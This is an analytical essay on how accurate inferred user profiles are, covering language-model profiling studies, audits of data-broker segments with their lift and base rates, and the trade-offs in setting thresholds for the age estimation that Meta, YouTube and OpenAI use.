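A classifier can assign only the labels it was trained on, using examples with known answers, whereas a language model can read a user's posts and describe any trait they seem to reveal. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, built AutoProfiler to find out how much an outsider could learn this way from pseudonymous accounts. It gives a language model four roles: planning the work, collecting posts in batches of ten, extracting personal details, and merging them into a profile while resolving contradictions. Each detail comes with supporting evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. In one example, a user's worry about fitting into a small sports car is a clue to their height.

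GPT-4 took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59 to profile one Twitter user, a task that took a person about an hour. AutoProfiler produced an average of 86 attributes per user for 250 very active Reddit users. If 10% of those were wrong, the average profile would contain about nine false statements.

Du and colleagues tested the system in three ways. In one, two of the researchers read 1,000 of the inferences and counted one as correct only if both agreed. They had no record of the Reddit users' true traits because the users were pseudonymous. By this standard, every inference with a confidence score of 4 or 5 was correct. But the researchers could check the inferences only against what users had written, so they couldn't detect whether a user had lied or joked, or had moved house since posting. The confidence scores also did little to separate strong inferences from weak ones, since 98% of them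 were 4 or 5.

The Twitter test came closer to checking profiles against facts about the person. It covered people who posted under their real names, and the researchers masked names, places and organisations in the posts. They compared the profiles of 20 academics and 100 PhD students with their own web pages, and found 88% of GPT-4's inferences correct for the academics and 90% for the students. Web pages are a better check on a person's job than on an illness, though. For 100 celebrities, the researchers gave a separate copy of GPT-4 each person's real name and had it assess whether each attribute was consistent with its information about them. It accepted 86%, but it may share some of the errors of the copy that wrote the profiles.

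The third test used 300 invented people, whose attributes are known because their creators chose them. GPT-4 got sex right for 94%, age for 81% and income for 76%, and the newer GPT-5 scored 96%, 85% and 79%. Du and colleagues caution that the invented users post much less and write shorter comments than the real Reddit users.

### Language models that read ads

People who never post can still reveal something through the ads they see. Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025), in *When Ads Become Profiles*, studied 891 Australian Facebook users who had installed a browser plugin that recorded their ads. The language model Gemini 2.0 Flash described each of the 435,314 ad views, summarised what the ads in each browsing session suggested about the user, and combined the summaries into a profile. The researchers checked every answer from the model against what the participants had reported about themselves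 in a questionnaire.

The table compares the model's accuracy with the accuracy of always guessing the participants' most common answer, calculated from the study's figures.

| Attribute | Possible answers | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 75% | 64% |
| Age | 7 | 41% | 21% |
| Employment | 3 | 62% | 57% |
| Education | 3 | 45% | 42% |
| Party preference | 5 | 40% | 37% |
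| Income | 12 | 9% | 16% |

The ads clearly contained information about age and gender. The model's age guesses were off by less than one bracket on average. It guessed education and party only slightly better than a program that ignored the ads, and it guessed income worse than that program did.

Chen and colleagues report much larger gains because they compared the model with guesses based on national statistics, which fitted the participants badly. More than three-quarters of participants had a degree, and the baseline for party preference always guessed the Liberal–National coalition, which only 3% preferred. The comparison is reasonable for judging what a stranger could infer, since a stranger wouldn't know the group's most common answers, but it exaggerates how much the ads reveal.

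Facebook's own systems also help determine who sees which ad, so the model may be recovering part of Facebook's profile of the user, including its mistakes.

### Language models that watch the screen

*Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) describes software that builds a profile from anything on a person's computer, such as emails or screenshots. The software writes statements about the user, for example that notifications from a certain website annoy them, and gives each a confidence score from 1 to 10. When new evidence arrives, it retrieves related statements and revises them. Each statement also has a decay rate, because "is a PhD student" remains true for longer than "is eating ice cream".

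In the first test, 18 people ran the software on their last 200 emails, and each judged ten of the full system's statements about them. They rated 76% of the statements as accurate, including all those with the highest confidence.

The test also measured calibration, meaning whether statements with a confidence of, say, 70% are true about 70% of the time. Shaikh and colleagues used the Brier score:

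Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one, and lower scores are better. A statement with a confidence of 0.8 adds 0.04 to the sum if it is true and 0.64 if it is false. The system scored 0.17, compared with 0.36 for a version that couldn't retrieve older statements. Shaikh and colleagues call this well calibrated. However, giving every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored 0.18, so the individual confidence scores added very little on this measure.

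In a second test, five people let the software monitor their screens for five days. They judged 79% of the sampled statements accurate, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 from giving every statement a 50% chance of being true. The main cause was underconfidence, meaning that statements were true more often than their confidence scores implied. This is safer than overconfidence, and rescaling the scores could correct some of it.

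Participants' agreement is also weaker evidence when a statement would fit almost anyone, such as "values their privacy", which was one of the statements rated accurate. Having participants also rate statements from a stranger's profile would show how much of the 76% comes from such general statements.

### Readable profiles and vectors

Written profiles can be at least as useful to a platform as vectors. LinkedIn tested the short text profiles described earlier in a program that predicts clicks. Replacing the program's hand-designed text inputs with the profiles raised its AUC from 0.743 to 0.769, while adding a user vector raised it only to 0.745. LinkedIn now rewrites up to 25 million of these profiles a day. In a live test, the profiles increased job applications by 1.2%.

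The text is also easier to contest, but only if the person it describes can see it. They can then read "seeking a warehouse job" and say that it is wrong. Arora and colleagues asked 20 LinkedIn employees to rate the factual accuracy of their own profiles, and the average rating was 4.05 out of 5. A larger evaluation used a language model to check whether the member's data supported each claim, and the best version scored 89.5%. This check would accept a false claim if the member's own page also contained it.

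Fluent wording can make a guess look like a fact. In one of LinkedIn's examples, the model received only a teacher's current role and education, but it wrote that the teacher's skills "include leadership, public speaking, and proficiency in Microsoft Office tools". The guess is plausible, but it is worded just like the facts around it. A vector can contain the same guess, but people are unlikely to mistake a list of numbers for a statement of fact. Arora and colleagues regard such additions to the text as useful because they fill gaps in the profiles of members with little data. However, LinkedIn also has the least evidence for checking guesses about those members.

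Linking each claim to its evidence makes guesses easier to spot. In *From Millions of Tweets to Actionable Insights*, Rahimzadeh, Hamzehpour and colleagues (2025) profiled 100 Iranian Twitter users on 15 political statements. For each statement, the model was instructed to list the tweets that showed the user's opinion, summarise them without adding any inference, and write nothing if there were none. The human answers used to check the profiles came from the same tweets, so this evaluation, too, tested the profiles against what the users wrote rather than against the users themselves.

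Shaikh and colleagues' software also stores the observations behind each statement, and users can edit or delete the statements. One participant found a false statement to which the software had assigned fairly high confidence, and recognised that it came from a phishing email the software had treated as evidence of the participant's interests. If the email had instead shifted a user vector, the participant would have had no written statement to dispute.

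## Checking whether profiles are correct

To check whether a profile is true, an auditor needs a second source of information about the same person, ideally one that the company didn't use to build the profile.

### The steps of a test

1. Choose the ground truth. This can be a survey, an official record or the person's own verdict on the label. All of these have faults. People misreport their income, official records cover few traits, and people accept vague labels.
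2. Match people to profiles using something both sources hold, such as a cookie or an email address. A wrong match can make a correct profile look false.
3. Compute precision.
4. Compare it with the base rate among the people in the test, which may differ from the national figure.
5. Count the people who dropped out because they had no profile, no match or no label.

Suppose an auditor surveys 1,000 people and finds 600 of them in a broker's data. The broker labels 200 of the 600 "male", and 110 of those are men, so precision is 55%. If half of the 600 are men, lift is 1.1. If 60% are men, lift is 0.92, and the label is worse at finding men than picking from the 600 at random. The result doesn't apply to the 400 people the auditor couldn't match.

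Pew Research Center's *Commercial Voter Files and the Study of U.S. Politics* (2018) compared five commercial voter files with what members of Pew's survey panel had said about themselves. Vendors build these files from state voter rolls and add predicted traits. The four files that estimated income put only 30% to 46% of people in the correct bracket out of four, compared with 25% for random guessing.

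The files looked more accurate on education. In three of them, at least six in ten college graduates with an education estimate were labeled correctly. But one of the three had no estimate for 57% of the people it matched. If graduates were as likely as others to lack an estimate, that file may have correctly identified only about a quarter of the graduates it matched. The file with the lowest match rate was also among the best on education and income, perhaps because people who are easy to match have left more records.

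### Testing 19 data brokers

In *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery*, Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019) tested more than 90 segments from 19 data brokers. They ran three studies with data from 2016.

The first tested the whole service that an advertiser buys. Six ad-buying platforms, which choose the websites and the brokers' data for a campaign, each ran a charity campaign in Australia. Their instructions were to show 100,000 ads to as many different men aged 25 to 54 as possible. The measurement company Nielsen then used its own panel and Facebook data to check who had seen the ads. On average, 59% of the ad views were by men in that age group, with a range from 40% to 72%.

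The second study tested the brokers alone. For four weeks, the researchers matched brokers' cookies to those of Pureprofile, a company that pays its members to answer surveys. For each cookie a broker had labelled, they looked up the age and gender the member had stated. The third study did the same for interests.

| Segment | Precision | Base rate used | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 25–54, through ad-buying platforms | 59% | 26.5% | 2.2 |
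| Men 25–54, brokers alone | 24.4% | 26.5% | 0.92 |
| Male | 42.3% | 50% | 0.85 |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% | 1.4 |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% | 1.8 |
| Interested in sports | 87.4% | 67% | 1.3 |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% | 1.7 |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% | 1.3 |

The platforms did far better than the brokers alone, but Neumann and colleagues can only speculate about why. The platforms could place ads on websites that men read, without profiling anyone. The two studies also used different panels.

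The brokers' data lists only the people who have a label, so a missing label could mean "not interested in sports" or "no data". The researchers could therefore compute precision but not sensitivity.

### Were the brokers really worse than chance?

A precision of 42.3% for "male" is strange because it is below the base rate. Brokers would have to give the label to women at a higher rate than to men, and an advertiser looking for men would find a larger share of them among people without the label.

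More likely, the panel wasn't half male. The 50% base rate comes from the general population, and the paper doesn't report what share of the matched panel members were men. If 42% were, picking members at random would also give 42% men, and lift would be about 1. Online survey samples can be this uneven. In a later US test of business segments, between 31% and 49% of the respondents in each group were men.

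But the spread between brokers, from 25.7% to 62.7%, is hard to attribute to the panel. The best broker's label had a lift of 1.25 if half the members were men, and 1.5 if 42% were. The worst broker did badly under either assumption, although its result is based on only 408 people.

The figure for men aged 25 to 54 comes mostly from tests of men aged 25 to 44, because most brokers didn't sell the wider age range. By the paper's population figures, men aged 25 to 44 are about 18% of internet users, not 26.5%. The lift would then be between 1.1 and 1.4, depending on whether the researchers also dropped people aged 45 to 54 from the sample. So the study supports the claim that these labels were often wrong and added little, but not the claim that they were worse than chance.

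The base rates for interests are even less certain. A member counted as interested in sports if they played, followed or attended any sport, or wanted to read about it, but the base rate of 67% came from a different survey with its own question. If 85% of the panel met the broad definition, the lift would fall from 1.3 to 1.03. For travel, the base rate was the share of Australians with a passport.

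In a small extra test of fashion segments with two brokers, the lift depended heavily on the choice of base rate. Precision was 31.8%. Neumann and colleagues used a base rate of 22.8%, midway between the share of Australians who had recently bought clothes online (41%) and the share who read fashion magazines (4.6%), which gives a lift of 1.4. The lift would be 0.8 using the first share alone and 6.9 using the second.

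### Families that share a computer

Brokers' "male" labels were right 51.4% of the time in households without children and 37.2% in households with them. Neumann and colleagues attribute the gap to shared devices. A browser that both parents use may be labeled "male" even though the panel member is the mother.

Sharing makes labels less accurate, but it can't by itself explain a precision of 37.2%. If sharing were so common that the label had no connection to which parent had joined the panel, precision would equal the share of men among the panel's parents. That share would be 50% if fathers and mothers had joined equally often. The 37% figure suggests that most of the parents in the panel were mothers. If so, some of the 14-point gap comes from who joined the panel rather than from the brokers' mistakes.

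One broker did almost equally well in both kinds of household, at 61.7% and 61.1%, while another fell from 66.7% to 37.6%. To isolate the effect of device sharing, an auditor would ask members how many people use each device and compare lift instead of precision.

### Whether the data is worth its price

Neumann and colleagues also compared the gain from targeting with its cost. Brokers' data costs an average of $1.33 per thousand ad views, regardless of the ad's price, and the platforms and specialists that run targeted campaigns charge a percentage on top. Dividing each price by the share of views that reach men aged 25 to 54 gives the cost of reaching the intended group.

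| Type of ad | Cost per 1,000 views | Share in target group | Cost per 1,000 views in target group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banner, targeted | $4.20 | 59% | $7.12 |
| Banner, untargeted | $1.67 | 26.5% | $6.30 |
| Video, targeted | $18.90 | 59% | $32.03 |
| Video, untargeted | $11.98 | 26.5% | $45.21 |

Targeting raised the cost of reaching these men by 13% with banner ads and lowered it by 29% with video ads. These figures assume the 59% accuracy that the platforms achieved. At the 24.4% that the brokers achieved alone, paying for targeting would lose money at any ad price.

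### A rarer audience

Targeting should be more useful for reaching rare groups than for reaching men, since about half the people an untargeted campaign reaches are men anyway. In a US field test from September 2019 to April 2020, researchers working with a large technology company bought segments of "IT decision-makers" from five brokers. They surveyed people in those segments who visited a certain network of websites and apps. A person counted as a decision-maker if their job included any responsibility for identifying IT needs, choosing suppliers or signing contracts.

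Of 600 visitors picked at random, 16% qualified. Three brokers had inferred the label from online behaviour, and only 9% to 11% of the people in their segments qualified, a lift of 0.6 to 0.7. The other two brokers sold lists of named people with job titles, and 16% and 18% of the people on those lists qualified, about the same as in the random group.

This test avoids the main weakness of the earlier one, because the base rate comes from the same websites and the same questions. But about half of the random visitors used browsers that block third-party cookies, compared with at most 28% of the people in any broker's segment. More than half of the people in the segments were 55 or older, and many had probably retired. Brokers that depend on cookies may be unable to track many of the people who make IT decisions. That failure also costs the advertiser money, so the test result should include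 it.

The researchers searched online for 1,354 of the names on the named lists. The job title was right for about 17% and the location for 22% to 26%, even though these lists were supposed to be reliable because they involve no guessing. Some of the wrong entries may once have been right, since people change jobs and move.

The websites' own data worked better. Of the visitors who had told the network that they were men aged 45 to 64, 23% were decision-makers. Among those who said they regularly read about technology or business, 28% to 42% were decision-makers, although these groups had only about 100 people or fewer. Data on stated reading habits is also cheaper, at roughly $0.81 per thousand views compared with $2.25 for the inferred segments. The network can also recognise its own visitors without matching them to anyone else's records, which saves the advertiser a step.

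### When records belong to somebody else

A broker can know the right facts about a person and attach them to the wrong device. The IT study tested this by sending the details of 100,000 of the listed people to companies that match such lists to online users. The researchers then sent the list again without street addresses or phone numbers, and with five digits added to each email address so that it should belong to nobody.

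Google matched 12% of the real entries and Facebook 20%, and both matched under 1% of the altered ones. One specialist matching service matched 75% of the real entries and 74% of the altered ones. It may have resorted to matching by name, and many people share the same name. Advertisers often choose a service by its match rate, but this service's high rate was no evidence that its matches were correct.

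Television ads delivered over the internet have a similar problem. A television has no cookies, so brokers commonly link its IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, to a home. *The Challenges of Using IP Address for Audience Identification and Measurement* (2025), by the data-checking company Truthset, compared six providers' links with samples of subscriber records from two internet companies and an online television service. Links between an IP address and a home were right 13% of the time on average, and the best provider's were right 18% of the time. Links between an IP address and an email address were right 16% of the time.

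Some of the errors are visible without ground truth. The internet companies' records showed one home per IP address, while the providers listed an average of 1.8, so at least 0.8 of every 1.8 links, or 44%, were wrong. In one household that Truthset examined, nine of the 11 IP addresses on file belonged to other people. Internet companies reassign addresses, and providers may keep the old ones because a bigger file is easier to sell.

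These errors compound when a campaign uses several links in a row. According to MediaPost's *The Match Game*, links between email and street addresses are right 51% of the time, with providers ranging from 32% to 69%. Truthset multiplies this rate by the 13% accuracy for IP addresses and the 43% accuracy of the demographic labels, and concludes that three cents of every advertising dollar reach the intended audience (0.13 × 0.51 × 0.43 = 0.029).

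That figure is too pessimistic for common traits, because it treats every wrong match as a miss. An ad meant for a woman in one home may reach a woman in another. If 20% of people are in the target group and wrong matches land at random, about 19% of the ads reach the group by chance, in addition to the 3% that are correctly matched. The total of 22% is little better than the 20% that would reach the group without targeting, for less money.

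### Showing people their own profiles

Some platforms let users see the interests and traits assigned to them, so researchers can ask users whether these are right. Hitlin and Rainie (2019), in *Facebook Algorithms and Personal Data*, did this for Pew with a representative sample of 963 US Facebook users. Fifty-nine percent said the list of categories described their interests very or somewhat accurately, though only 13% chose "very accurately". Another 27% said it did not describe them accurately, and most of the rest had no categories to judge.

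Facebook had also given 51% of the users a political label, and 73% of those people considered it accurate. Among those with a label, 36% of self-described moderates said it was wrong, compared with 25% of conservatives and 20% of liberals. About a fifth of users had a label for "multicultural affinity", meaning that their activity fitted an ethnic group's culture. Of these, 60% said they felt a strong affinity with the group, and 57% said they belonged to it. Whether the label is correct depends on whether it means affinity or membership, and an advertiser could easily take it to mean race.

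For *Quantity vs. Quality* (2019), Bashir, Farooq and colleagues recruited 220 people in Pakistan and the United States and collected their profiles from Google, Facebook and two data brokers, BlueKai and eXelate. Each participant rated 20 interests drawn at random from their Google, Facebook and eXelate profiles. Participants were strongly interested in only 27% of them.

The studies asked different questions, which explains at least part of the gap between 59% and 27%. Somebody may call a list of 40 interests "somewhat accurate" even if half the entries are wrong, but will mark each wrong entry when asked about them individually. Neither study had users also rate a stranger's profile, so we can't calculate a lift for either. Some of the interests would fit almost anyone, such as "food", "music" and "movies", which were among the most common in Bashir and colleagues' data.

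The companies' profiles of the same person also had little in common. Facebook's averaged 524 interests, enough to cover most of what the others contained, but the typical overlap between the other companies' profiles was 25% or less. The profiles could all still be correct, since a person can have many interests and each company may see only some of them. But a person who corrects one profile leaves most of the claims in the others unchanged.

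Bashir and colleagues also asked participants about the ads, because an advertiser could object that people are poor judges of their own interests. Someone may not realise they want a new car, for example, until they see an ad for one. Participants mostly found ads useful when they cared about the underlying interest and not when they didn't. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, because people may forget ads that influenced them and the researchers had no record of what anybody bought.

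Google's age and gender labels were much more accurate. *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (Reitinger, Wen and colleagues, 2023) followed 158 US users for a week in late 2022. Google had the right gender for 95% of those it labelled and the right age range for 89%. None of the four non-binary participants had a correct gender label. In an earlier study with data from 2016, neither label was right more than about 75% of the time.

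Every participant was signed in, so much of this large improvement may come from Google taking their age and gender from their account settings rather than guessing them. A test of inference would have to exclude everyone who had given Google these details. Whether Google guessed the details or was given them hardly matters to an advertiser, but having users' own answers helps explain why a platform's labels can be right so much more often than a broker's.

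Of the people who finished the study, 42 had no usable profile, so the figures don't cover users who had turned off personalised ads or weren't signed in. Reitinger and colleagues also found signs that the page is incomplete. About 3% of the interests Google displayed were on sensitive subjects, compared with 9% of those the researchers inferred from the same people's browsing. Google may avoid making such inferences, or it may make them and leave them off the page, in which case users can't correct them.

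### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Neumann and colleagues' broker figures are ten years old, and no independent researchers appear to have repeated their test on current segments. The newest figures come mostly from Truthset. According to Digiday's *Future of TV Briefing*, the company checks data from 22 providers against a panel of 1.4 million people and found an average error rate of 55% across 25 demographic categories. That average is hard to interpret without the base rate of each category.

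PPC Land (2026) reports that gender labels were right 61% of the time, labels for the presence of children 41% and age labels 13%. If half of the people were women, the gender labels had a lift of about 1.2. The 13% for age could be better or worse than chance, depending on how narrow the age ranges were. The difference between 42% in 2016 and 61% here doesn't show that gender labels have improved, because the two tests used different people, brokers and methods.

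A second company, Adstra, reported in July 2026 that only 23% of residential IP addresses reached the intended location. PPC Land points out that both companies sell products meant to fix the errors they measure. That gives them a reason to look for bad results, though Adstra used data from another seller and Truthset used internet companies' own records, which are a strong ground truth.

Brokers also quote these audits when the results suit them. Experian's *How accurate third-party data leads the way for advertisers* cites a Truthset analysis from early 2026 that ranked Experian first in accuracy for ten attributes. But a rank doesn't show how precise the data is. In the test of IP addresses, the provider that came first was wrong 82% of the time.

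### "Advertisers need lift, not truth"

Sellers can reasonably reply to all these results that a false label can still help an advertiser find a customer, as with Eli and the toy shop. Hitlin and Rainie note that someone who doesn't call themselves a liberal may still behave like people who do, and this may be enough for the advertiser.

In the earlier cluster of 1,000 supposed parents, 700 really have children. If 5% of parents buy a certain toy, and so do 4% of the aunts and teachers wrongly labelled as parents, the cluster produces 35 + 12 = 47 sales. A random group of 1,000 people would include 400 parents, and if 1% of the others buy the toy, the group produces 20 + 6 = 26 sales. Removing the 300 false parents from the cluster would make the label correct for everyone in it, but the shop would lose 12 sales.

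The defence works here because the mislabelled people also want the product. They don't want maternity leave advice or a school place, so showing them ads for those is a waste. In such cases, accurate labels can be worth money to advertisers. TVREV's *Household Identity Study Reveals Marketing Waste, Opportunities For Improvement* reports Truthset's finding that removing inaccurate data raised the return on a set of campaigns from $1.08 to $1.54.

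Segments also have to produce lift, and sellers rarely show that they do. For several of the segments that Neumann and colleagues tested, the lift was too small to cover the cost of the data, and in the IT study the inferred segments did worse than no targeting. An advertiser can measure lift in sales by showing the same ad to a segment and to randomly chosen people, then comparing what each group buys. Many instead judge the data by how well a campaign seems to have done. Truthset points out that this measurement often relies on the same faulty links between devices and homes. Because of a broker's mistake, an ad can go to the wrong house and then be credited with a purchase that the people there never made.

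Lift is also an average over a group, so it can't justify a decision about one person. *Who's buying your personal data* (Lecher, 2026) lists insurers and banks among the buyers of consumer data, and describes a major broker's files on people's weight and drinking habits. A label for heavy drinking may be very useful to a company advertising alcohol-free beer, even if most people with the label drink little. Each wrong label costs the beer company a fraction of a cent, but if an insurer used the label to set premiums, the mislabelled people would be overcharged.

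## Setting a threshold, with age estimation as the example

In the gym example, the platform labelled everyone whose probability was above 50%, but the formula didn't require that number. A classifier produces a score, and someone at the company has to choose the threshold, the score at which the platform starts to treat a user differently. A badly chosen threshold for gym members wastes some advertising, but the choice has more serious effects in age estimation, where the result determines what people may see and do.

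Meta, YouTube and OpenAI now estimate from behaviour whether a user is under 18, and their estimate can override the birth date the user entered. On 9 November 2026, Meta announced that it was extending this to Instagram accounts worldwide. Meta expects to move millions more teenagers into restricted accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Expands Instagram AI Age Estimation to Teens Worldwide* (2026).

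### How the companies estimate age

YouTube estimates a user's age from the types of videos they search for, the categories they have watched and how long the account has existed. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists the general topics a user talks about, the times of day they are active and the age of the account. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*, published when the rollout began in January 2026, adds the user's stated age.

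Meta's *New AI-Powered Age Assurance Measures to Place Teens in Age-Appropriate Experiences* (2026) describes software that searches posts, comments, captions and bios for clues such as birthday celebrations and school grades. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement bets on AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Instagram also considers what people like and linger on, who their friends are and when they log in. Someone who is offline during school hours is likely to be of school age, but could also be a teacher, who may post about grades too.

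Companies such as Yoti and Persona use a different technique, estimating age from a selfie or a short video of the person's face. The person has to cooperate, and the estimate describes whoever is in front of the camera. A platform can estimate age from behaviour on every account without anyone's cooperation, but that estimate describes the account, which several people may share.

Meta also uses a method that falls between the two. In some countries, its software scans the photos and videos that people post for visual signs of age. eWeek's *Meta Launches AI Age Checks for Teens Without Accuracy Data* points out that the age of a person in a picture doesn't show who runs the account. For example, a mother might post pictures of her 12-year-old. A Meta post that Ortutay quotes gave "height or bone structure" as examples of these signs. On 31 July 2026, Meta added a correction to its description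 of the method, stating that the software doesn't use biometric data to identify whether someone is underage.

### What a flagged account loses

Platforms restrict the accounts of users they classify as under 18. YouTube turns off personalised ads, blocks age-restricted videos and limits repeated recommendations of some kinds of content. OpenAI moves these users to ChatGPT for Teens, which has no ads and reduces content such as graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role-play. Instagram limits who can message them and filters sensitive posts, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings.

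Meta has a second threshold, for children under 13, who may not use its services at all. It deactivates accounts it suspects belong to them, and the account holder must prove their age to prevent deletion.

In most of the United States, adults whom Meta mistakes for teenagers will soon face tighter restrictions. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that on 26 August 2026 a federal judge signed a settlement between Meta and state attorneys general, who had accused the company of harming children's mental health. The settlement limits teenagers to two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined. It also locks them out from midnight to 6 a.m., except for messaging, according to EFF (2026), which opposes the agreement. Meta may have chosen its threshold for flagging users as teenagers when a wrongly flagged adult only got a filtered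 feed. That threshold could be too low once those adults are also locked out at night.

### Two thresholds on a million accounts

Suppose the owners of a million accounts say they are adults, but 5% of them are minors. The platform restricts every account that scores above its threshold.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 1% |
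| Minors restricted | 45,000 | 30,000 |
| Minors missed | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Adults restricted | 47,500 | 9,500 |

With the lower threshold, the platform leaves only one minor in ten with adult settings, but just over half of the accounts it restricts belong to adults. With the higher threshold, it restricts 38,000 fewer adults but leaves two minors in five with adult settings.

Overall, the lower threshold restricts about one adult for each minor it catches. Compared with the higher threshold, however, it catches 15,000 more minors and restricts 38,000 more adults, or about 2.5 adults for each additional minor. It is the better choice only if missing a minor is more than 2.5 times as bad as restricting an adult.

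The same reasoning gives a rule for single accounts. Let p be the probability that the user is a minor, M the harm of missing a minor and A the harm of restricting an adult. Leaving the account alone has an expected cost of p × M, and restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A. The platform should therefore restrict the account when:

p > A / (A + M)

If missing a minor is four times as bad as restricting an adult, the platform should restrict an account when the probability that its user is a minor is above 20%. Deleting an account does more damage than filtering its feed, so deletion needs a higher threshold. If wrongly deleting an adult's account were four times as bad as missing a minor, that threshold would be 80%. The rule works only if the scores are well calibrated. Someone also has to decide how bad each error is, which depends on how they value children's safety and adults'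 freedom.

The right threshold for a whole platform also depends on how many minors are registered as adults. If they made up 1% of the accounts instead of 5%, switching to the lower threshold would restrict 13 more adults for each additional minor caught. Companies can't look up this share, because these minors have given adult birth dates.

Better evidence of age can reduce both kinds of error, while moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other. Meta wants app stores to verify ages and pass them on, and the settlement requires it to consider age signals from Apple's and Google's systems. Ortutay reports that Google objected to Meta's proposal because it doesn't cover desktop computers or other devices that families share. On a shared tablet, the age signal might describe the parent who set it up rather than the child using it.

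### Which error rates are public

None of the three companies has published an error rate for its behavioural estimates. OpenAI acknowledges that its system "is not perfect", and YouTube wrote before the US launch in 2025 that the approach was "working well" in other countries. Meta reported in May 2026 that it had moved millions of accounts into teen settings, a figure that includes any adults it mistook for teenagers. In the example above, a company could announce that it had protected 92,500 accounts, even though 47,500 of them belonged to adults.

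eWeek notes that Meta has also published no breakdown by demographic group, no figures for accuracy near ages 13, 16 and 18, and no clear explanation of whether a person reviews a case before the restrictions apply. Meta does write that AI was more accurate than human reviewers alone at assessing reports of underage accounts, but again gives no figures.

User complaints can't establish the false-positive rate. Android Authority found many Reddit posts by adults whom YouTube had mistaken for minors, and concluded that the system seemed prone to such errors. But if a platform has 100 million adult users, a false-positive rate of only 0.1% would affect 100,000 people, so many posts could appear whether the rate was 0.1% or 5%.

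There is somewhat more evidence about estimating age from faces. Matt Kaufman, chief safety officer of the gaming site Roblox, said in 2025 that its face-based system estimates the age of people between about five and 25 to within one or two years. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested such software in 2024 and found no algorithm that clearly outperformed the others. These results don't apply to estimates based on watch histories or conversations. Even for faces, an error of two years is large when the limit is 18, because the software could take a 17-year-old for 19. A platform could require an estimated age of at least 20, but it would turn away many 18- and 19-year-olds.

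The Meta settlement sets the only numerical limits, which EFF reproduces. They cap the "false positive rate", which in the settlement means the share of minors whom a method mistakes for adults. These are the missed minors in the example above, so a cap of 10% requires a sensitivity of at least 90%.

| Age of the minor | Methods bought from other companies | Meta's own methods, after one year | Meta's own methods, after two years |
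|---|---|---|---|
| 13–15 | 3% | 7% | 5% |
| 16–17 | 10% | 14% | 10% |

The first caps apply from late August 2027, so they do not show how well Meta's system works today. They are stricter for younger teenagers, which makes sense if missing a 13-year-old does more harm than missing someone who is nearly 18. They do not count minors who trick the method, perhaps by having an older sibling take the selfie, so the share who get through could be higher than the caps allow. The caps would also be easier to meet if the test included many teenagers who gave their real age, because they are easy to classify.

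### No cap on misjudged adults

EFF objects that the settlement doesn't limit the opposite error, mistaking an adult for a minor. Without such a limit, Meta can meet the caps with any method, however poor, by lowering the threshold far enough, even to the point of treating every user as a minor.

Suppose that 40,000 of the 50,000 minors in the example are 16 or 17 and the rest are 13 to 15. After two years, Meta's own methods would be allowed to miss at most 4,000 of the older group and 500 of the younger one, or 4,500 in total. The lower threshold in the example would not quite meet that limit, because it misses 5,000 minors, and it also restricts 47,500 adults. Meta's actual system may separate minors from adults better or worse than this invented one.

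Meta has a commercial reason to avoid misjudging adults, since people limited to two hours a day on Instagram see fewer ads. But this reason is weakest for light users. If Meta misjudges someone who uses the app for ten minutes a day, it loses almost no ad revenue, although that person may miss messages or posts that matter to them.

Some users also count as teenagers without any age assessment, which effectively sets their threshold at zero. These are users who decline an assessment and new users whom Meta hasn't assessed two weeks after they open an account. The new users get teen status whatever age they stated, though the settlement specifies separate protections for those who said they were adults.

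### How an adult appeals

OpenAI lets users see in their settings whether it treats them as under 18, which is more than most companies reveal about an inferred attribute. It emails adults it moves to the teen version, and they can verify their age through Persona with a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a birth date or an age estimate. Once a user verifies their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. Until then, the prediction can change, so OpenAI may reclassify someone it has long treated as an adult.

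YouTube accepts a credit card or a government ID as proof of age and, according to Android Authority, a selfie. Instagram users in the UK, Canada and Australia can send a selfie or an ID through Yoti, according to Particle.news' *Instagram Expands AI Age Checks to Auto-Move Suspected Teens Into Teen Accounts*. Meta promises to delete IDs within 30 days. Ruchica S's *Instagram’s AI Thinks You’re a Teen. How Do You Prove It Wrong?* (2026) advises adults whose birth date is already correct to respond to the notice in the app or report the problem through Instagram's support pages.

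Under the settlement, Meta must offer an easily visible way to appeal, decide appeals promptly and give a reason for each decision. But it must also monitor adult accounts for signs that a teenager has cheated the age check, and require another check if it finds any. The teacher who proves their age will still behave like a teacher, so Meta may well require another check from them.

An appeal can restore an adult's full access, but the adult has to supply a document, a card number or an image of their face. If 60% of the 47,500 restricted adults appealed and all of them succeeded, 28,500 would regain full access and 19,000 would remain restricted. If the company used successful appeals to measure its errors, it would miss those 19,000 adults, as well as every minor it mistook for an adult, since those minors have no reason to appeal. To measure both kinds of error, it would have to verify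 the ages of a random sample of users, including those it didn't restrict.

Many adults don't want to provide this proof. In August 2025, Biometric Update's *AI age assurance not a hit with YouTube users* reported that a petition against YouTube's system had nearly 100,000 signatures. The petition warned that uploading an ID puts personal information at serious risk. EFF similarly argues that age checks link people's offline identity to what they do online, and that the data can be leaked, stolen or misused. Quick deletion reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The settlement requires deletion only within a "reasonable" time, which EFF notes is undefined, and Meta can keep some data about each check for longer to detect cheating.

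The main argument for estimating age from behaviour is that fewer adults are asked for documents. Checking everyone's ID would require documents from all 950,000 adults in the example, whereas with the lower threshold the platform would ask at most 47,500 of them. But it has to analyse the behaviour of all million users to guess their age.

### Weighing the two errors

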